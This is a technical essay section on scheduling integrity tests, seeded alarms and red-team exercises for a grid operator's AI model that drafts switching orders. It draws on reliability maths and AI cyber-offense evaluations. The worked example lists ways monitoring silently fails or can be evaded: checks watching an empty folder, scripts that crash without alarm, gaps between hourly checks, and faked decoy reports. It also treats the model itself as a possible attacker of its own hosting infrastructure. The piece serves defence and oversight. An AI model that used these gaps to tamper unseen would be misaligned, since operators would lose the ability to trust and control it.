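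## A worked test schedule for one high-criticality system

None of the AI rules specifies how often the grid operator should attack its own integrity controls, so the operator has to work out an interval itself. Suppose its model now drafts switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for opening and closing switches so that a crew can work safely on a power line. A wrong order could black out a town or put voltage on a line that somebody is repairing. An engineer checks every draft, but may check less carefully after a thousand correct ones.

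The system is hypothetical, and every number in this table is an assumption that a real operator should replace with figures from its own records.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Recorded changes to the model, its files or its servers | 10 a year |
| Chance that a change silently breaks the hash alarm | 4% |
| Silent failures with other causes, such as an expired password | 0.1 a year |
| All silent failures (10 × 4% + 0.1) | 0.5 a year |
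| Share of silent failures that a seeded test can reveal | 80% |
| Cost of one person's work for a day | $1,000 |

### How long an alarm stays broken

A hash alarm that has failed looks the same as a working one that has detected no change. Industrial engineers have this problem with shutdown valves, which normally stay open and must close in an emergency. They run proof tests, which operate the equipment to reveal hidden failures. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes IEC 61511, a safety standard for the process industry, which requires companies to use the chance that equipment will fail when needed to calculate how often to test it.

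The operator can borrow the calculation. Suppose that a control works at the start of an interval and fails silently at an average rate r. The chance that it still works after time t is e^(−rt). Averaging the chance of failure over the whole interval T gives the fraction of time for which the control is broken:

1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give the general version and call the result the average probability of failure on demand. With r at 0.5 a year, the operator gets these figures:

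| Test interval | Share of time broken | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 48% | 176 |
| One year | 21% | 78 |
| Three months | 6% | 22 |
| One month | 2% | 7.5 |
| One week | 0.5% | 1.7 |

When rT is small, rT/2 is close enough, so anyone can check the monthly figure in their head.

The least certain input is r, the assumed failure rate of the hash alarm. It is nearly 30 times the rate for a component in one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, which fails about twice in a million hours. The higher rate seems reasonable for software whose settings people keep editing, but it is a guess. Monthly tests would leave the alarm broken 0.4% of the time if r were 0.1 a year, and 8% of the time if r were 2 a year. The operator should therefore start with monthly tests and revise r after a year or two of results.

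The formula is also valid only if failures happen by chance, independently of the attack. An intruder could switch the alarm off before replacing a file, so the true risk is higher than these percentages.

The figures leave out repairs, which add about r times the length of each repair. If the operator takes two weeks to repair the alarm, this adds about seven days a year, almost as much as hidden failures do under monthly tests. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a duplicated safety system provides no protection during month-long repairs, which account for 57 times as much lost protection as hidden failures. Repair time doesn't count if the plant is in a safe state meanwhile. For the operator, that could mean having engineers write switching orders by hand until the alarm works again.

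A second alarm would help if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. By the formulas in the same slides, two fully independent alarms with monthly tests would both be broken at the same time for about five hours a year. If one failure in ten disabled both, perhaps because they use the same list of folders, the figure would be about 22 hours.

### Tests triggered by changes

Under the assumptions, four-fifths of silent failures come from recorded changes, so the operator knows when most of them are likely to happen. If it tests the alarm within a day of each change as well as every month, failures caused by changes last a day at most and add up to 0.4 days a year. The others add 1.5 days. This schedule therefore gives a total of 1.9 days, close to the result of weekly testing, with 22 tests a year instead of 52.

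The test should match the change:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint, adapter or system prompt | Try to load a copy with one altered value |
| New driver, disk or server | Plant a harmless altered file on that machine |
| New storage or release system | Try to release a file with only one approval, by the normal and emergency routes |
| New alarm rule or on-call list | Set off the alarm and time the response |
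| Break-in at a supplier | Compare everything from that supplier with a manifest from a separate channel |

A new checkpoint also needs a model audit. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep a signed record of each checkpoint's training data sources, training settings and evaluation results. The operator could ask for that record and rerun some of the evaluations. A large difference between the new scores and the recorded ones would be a reason to delay the release.

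Tests triggered by a change run only if someone records the change. If an engineer edits an alarm rule directly on a server without recording it, no test runs, so the monthly tests have to continue.

### How long tampering goes undetected

Some checks can miss tampering even when they are working properly. Suppose every 90 days the operator picks 200 old maintenance jobs at random, has the model draft the orders again, and compares them with the approved ones. Assume each round has a 50% chance of revealing any tampering with the model, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

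Call the interval T and the chance of detection p. Tampering that starts at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next check. The average number of checks needed is 1/p, so an average of 1/p − 1 checks fail before one succeeds, and each failure adds another T. The mean time to detection is:

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With T at 90 days and p at 0.5, this gives 135 days. Lundteigen and Rausand use similar reasoning to calculate that their example component would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one.

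The operator can shorten the 135-day mean by checking more often or by improving the check. Halving T to 45 days brings the mean down to 67.5 days. Doubling p to 1, by asking questions that always reveal the tampering, brings it down to 45 days without adding rounds, although this may be much harder to do.

Some detections would also take much longer than the mean. After four rounds, one tampered model in 16 would still be in service. If the operator kept its logs for only 90 days, the records of the original break-in would often be gone by the time the tampering was detected. The operator should keep logs for well beyond the mean time to detection, which for this check might mean two years.

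### Changes that a check cannot see

The 135-day figure depends on each round having a fresh chance of detecting tampering. Suppose the operator uses the same 200 jobs every time and the attacker has altered only the orders for one substation. The first round will reveal the change if the 200 jobs include that substation, but otherwise repeating the test will never reveal it.

| Rounds | Tampering found, new jobs each time | Tampering found, same jobs each time |
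|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 50% |
| 12 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The table assumes that the fixed set of jobs can reveal half of all possible changes. Running those jobs every hour would reveal that half sooner but still miss the rest. Similarly, comparing hashes more often would not detect poisoning that occurred before the developer signed the model.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide hidden failures into those a test can reveal and those it can't. The test's coverage is the share it can reveal. The rest stay hidden until a more thorough test finds them or the equipment fails when someone needs it. The slides describe a partial test for shutdown valves, in which engineers close a valve by 15% or 20% between full tests to see whether it is stuck, without stopping production. Such a test would miss a valve that moves freely but doesn't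 seal.

A seeded test, the operator's partial test, can show that the alarm detects an altered adapter in a known folder, but it can't reveal a way around the alarm that nobody has thought of. If seeded tests cover 80% of failures, the other 20% can't be found until a red team tests the system. The table applies the earlier formula to each group and adds the results, on the generous assumption that a red team finds everything the seeded tests miss.

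| Seeded tests | Coverage | Red-team exercise | Alarm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 80% | Every three years | 15% of the time |
| Weekly | 80% | Every three years | 14% |
| Monthly | 80% | Yearly | 6% |
| Monthly | 95% | Every three years | 6% |

Running the seeded tests every week hardly helps, because most of the remaining time comes from failures they can't detect. A yearly red-team exercise helps much more, and widening the seeded tests to cover 95% of failures works about as well. The operator won't know the exact coverage but can estimate it by counting how many of a red team's findings the seeded tests should have caught.

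Rausand and Lundteigen point out that companies add partial tests either to make a plant safer or to put off expensive full tests. The operator could easily start with the first aim and slip into the second, using twelve good monthly results as an excuse to postpone the red team. Those results give no information about the failures that only a red team would find.

### What seeded tests prove

An alarm that passes a run of seeded tests may still have a higher miss rate than most people would expect. If it misses a fraction m of altered files, the chance that it detects n in a row is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest miss rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

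| Detections without a miss | Highest miss rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An operator that plants one altered file a month would need almost five years to show a miss rate below 5%. By then it would have replaced much of the system, so the early results would describe equipment it no longer uses. If it planted five files a month, it would need a year.

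The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what an attacker might do, so the testers should vary the file, the folder, the server, the account and the time of day.

The number of tests matters most for the parts of a control that perform inconsistently. A hash comparison that reads a file and has the right manifest will detect a change every time, so one test per folder is nearly enough for that part. The on-call engineer may respond within ten minutes one night and sleep through the alarm on another, and only repeated tests can measure how often that happens. A test should therefore count as a detection only if somebody receives the alarm, identifies the altered file and responds within a set time, such as 30 minutes.

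If the alarm misses one file, the operator needs 93 tests instead of 59 to show a miss rate below 5%. However, the operator should find out why the alarm failed, repair it and start counting again from zero, rather than just carry on testing to improve the average.

### Attacks that take hours

These calculations leave out the attacker's speed, which seems to have changed a lot in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke into its hardest network yet, which had stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberate way in. The models started without a password and had to take control of the Windows systems in the fictional company's research division.

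GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed (Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). By the seeded-test formula, 12 successes out of 12 still allow a failure rate of up to 22%, which an attacker could tolerate. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)), and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation.

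Eight months earlier, the best model had struggled with a much easier target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model took over a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the same attack would take people 20 hours. The model failed on a range called Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment and so is closer to the grid operator's situation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model took over the first network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. Attackers can therefore become more capable even when no developer has announced a new model.

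This speed is the best argument for shorter intervals. With monthly tests, a new fault lasts about 15 days on average before the next test. An attacker who needs three months might still be at work when the test reveals the fault, but one who needs 15 hours could complete the attack more than 20 times. Weekly tests would still leave time for about five attacks. Only automated checks run often enough to have a chance of revealing a fault before an attack that takes hours is complete, so the operator should automate as much of each seeded test as it can.

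For scheduling full exercises, the pace of AI improvement matters more than the length of an attack. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued, it would grow about sixfold in a year and 200-fold over the banks' three-year cycle. The 200-fold figure is not a forecast, since AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction and its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. But a three-year-old red-team report would probably describe attackers much weaker than today's. The operator can update its attack scenarios every year without paying for a full exercise each time. Help Net Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

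The Zero Energy result has important limits. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to break into, so the attack was closer to an assumed-access test than to one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

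The safeguards may not limit attackers for long. According to the NCSC, models with public weights trail the best ones by four to six months, so similar abilities will probably be freely available during 2027. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in 2025.

The lack of a security team is the bigger limit here, because the operator's tests mostly check whether anyone notices. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In that evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that never solved Zero Energy. The newer model seems much better at breaking in but hardly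 better at evading detection, which makes a working alarm more valuable.

Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff had several models search a staging copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real ones. The operator can repeat an exercise of this size every quarter.

### The schedule

The resulting schedule puts the cheapest tests closest together. Its costs are assumptions too, in days of work per year.

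| Test | When | Scope | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Every hour and at each load | All files in the manifest, the live system prompt, alarm settings, software versions | 20 |
| Seeded tests | Monthly, five changes each | Different files, servers, accounts and shifts | 36 |
| Tests after changes | Within a day | The changed part and its alarm | 10 |
| AI-assisted attack on a copy | Quarterly | Routes from the office network to the weights | 20 |
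| Assumed-access exercise | Every two years | Four weeks, from an engineer's account and the model's own account | 40 |
| Full covert exercise | Every two years, alternating with the one above | At least 12 weeks, from outside, including suppliers that have agreed | 250 |

The schedule averages 376 days of work a year, at a cost of $376,000, and the full exercise accounts for two-thirds of that. Each full exercise takes 500 days of work. Five testers working for 12 weeks account for 300 of those days, and the other 200 go to threat research, the operator's own staff, reports and a replay. The assumed-access exercise takes 80 days.

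With the two exercises alternating, a red team attacks every year. If each exercise found everything the seeded tests miss, the alarm would be broken about 6% of the time instead of 15%. A four-week exercise will probably miss more than a full one, so the real figure should be between 6% and 15%. Running the full exercise every year would cost another $210,000 a year and leave little time for slow repairs. The operator could reasonably choose the banks' three-year interval for the full exercise if it kept a smaller one in each of the other years.

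The hourly comparison should run at a random minute within each hour. If an intruder replaces an adapter at 2:05 and restores the original at 2:55, a randomly timed check has a 50-in-60 chance of catching the change. Random timing can leave almost two hours between checks, so the operator should wait two hours before counting a seeded test as missed.

The assumed-access exercise includes the model's own account because the attacker could be the model itself or someone controlling it through its inputs. The experts that Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked work on AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness.

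Even the full exercise will be weaker than an attack by a determined state. Banerjee and Aarne describe a standard operation by a leading state-backed group as about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. Five testers working for 12 weeks can't match that, so the operator should give them leg-ups, as in the European bank tests. If they still fail, the operator has learned only that the system withstood a group of that size with that much help, and a state might still succeed.

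The control-room manager can halt any test at once, and no test starts during a storm or a serious fault on the grid. Testers never change the wording of a live switching order. They plant only harmless files on live servers and keep a list of them so they can remove them. If the red team finds a security hole that outsiders could use right away, it reports the hole the same day, even if this spoils the exercise.

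Other rules cover when to stop using the model. If a real file doesn't match the manifest, engineers write the orders by hand. If an alarm fails a seeded test, nobody releases a new version until the operator has put temporary protection in place.

The operator also needs a rule for when to cut back on testing, or the schedule will only grow. After 59 detections in a row, it could cut the seeded tests from five a month to two, then return to five after any miss. It should drop an automated check that has never failed only if a seeded test shows that another check detects the same change.

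### One finding from test to permanent check

Suppose that on 3 March 2027 the testers plant five harmless changes. The hourly comparison detects four, but the fifth, an altered adapter on the standby server, raises no alarm within two hours. The testers remove the file and report the finding, and the control-room manager takes the standby server out of service that afternoon. If the main server fails while the standby is out of service, engineers will have to write the orders by hand.

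The head of the server team becomes the owner, with two weeks to make the repair. She finds that an engineer replaced the standby server's disk on 12 February and renamed the adapter folder. The comparison script kept checking the old folder, which was now empty, so it found no mismatches and reported a pass every hour for 19 days.

The disk replacement should have triggered a test, but the maintenance team recorded it in its own system, which didn't notify the testers. The finding has three causes: the wrong folder name, a script that reports a pass when the folder is empty, and a disk replacement recorded where the testers wouldn't see it. Correcting only the folder name would have been enough to pass the original test, but the other two causes would have remained.

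The owner also has to find out whether anyone used the gap. She compares every file on the standby server with the signed manifest, and they all match. An intruder could have replaced a file and then put it back, so she also reads the log of disk changes for those 19 days and finds nothing unusual.

By 8 March the script checks the right folder and fails if the number of files it reads differs from the number in the manifest. Maintenance work on the model's servers now automatically opens a test request. On 10 March the same testers repeat the original change, and the alarm reaches the on-call engineer after 40 minutes. They then vary the attack. The script detects altered base weights and an empty folder, but it crashes without raising an alarm when the testers remove its permission to read the folder.

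The owner adds a rule that the monitoring system must raise an alarm if two hours pass without a result. On 16 March the testers rerun the original attack and all the variations, and every one raises an alarm. The repair has taken 13 days. A search finds the same script on three other machines. On one of them, the server for the training simulator, the script is also checking an old folder.

To make the test permanent, the owner puts a decoy in each folder, a small file whose hash deliberately doesn't match the manifest. The model never loads it. The script must report the decoy every time it runs, and the monitoring system raises an alarm if the report is missing. If this check had been in place in February, the wrong folder name, which lasted 19 days, would have triggered an alarm within about two hours.

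The decoy works like a seeded test that runs every hour, but it doesn't show whether the on-call engineer would respond. An attacker who knew about it could also send the expected report while hiding a real change. The monthly tests therefore continue, and the count of detections restarts at zero. In April the testers delete one of the decoys without warning to see whether anyone notices.
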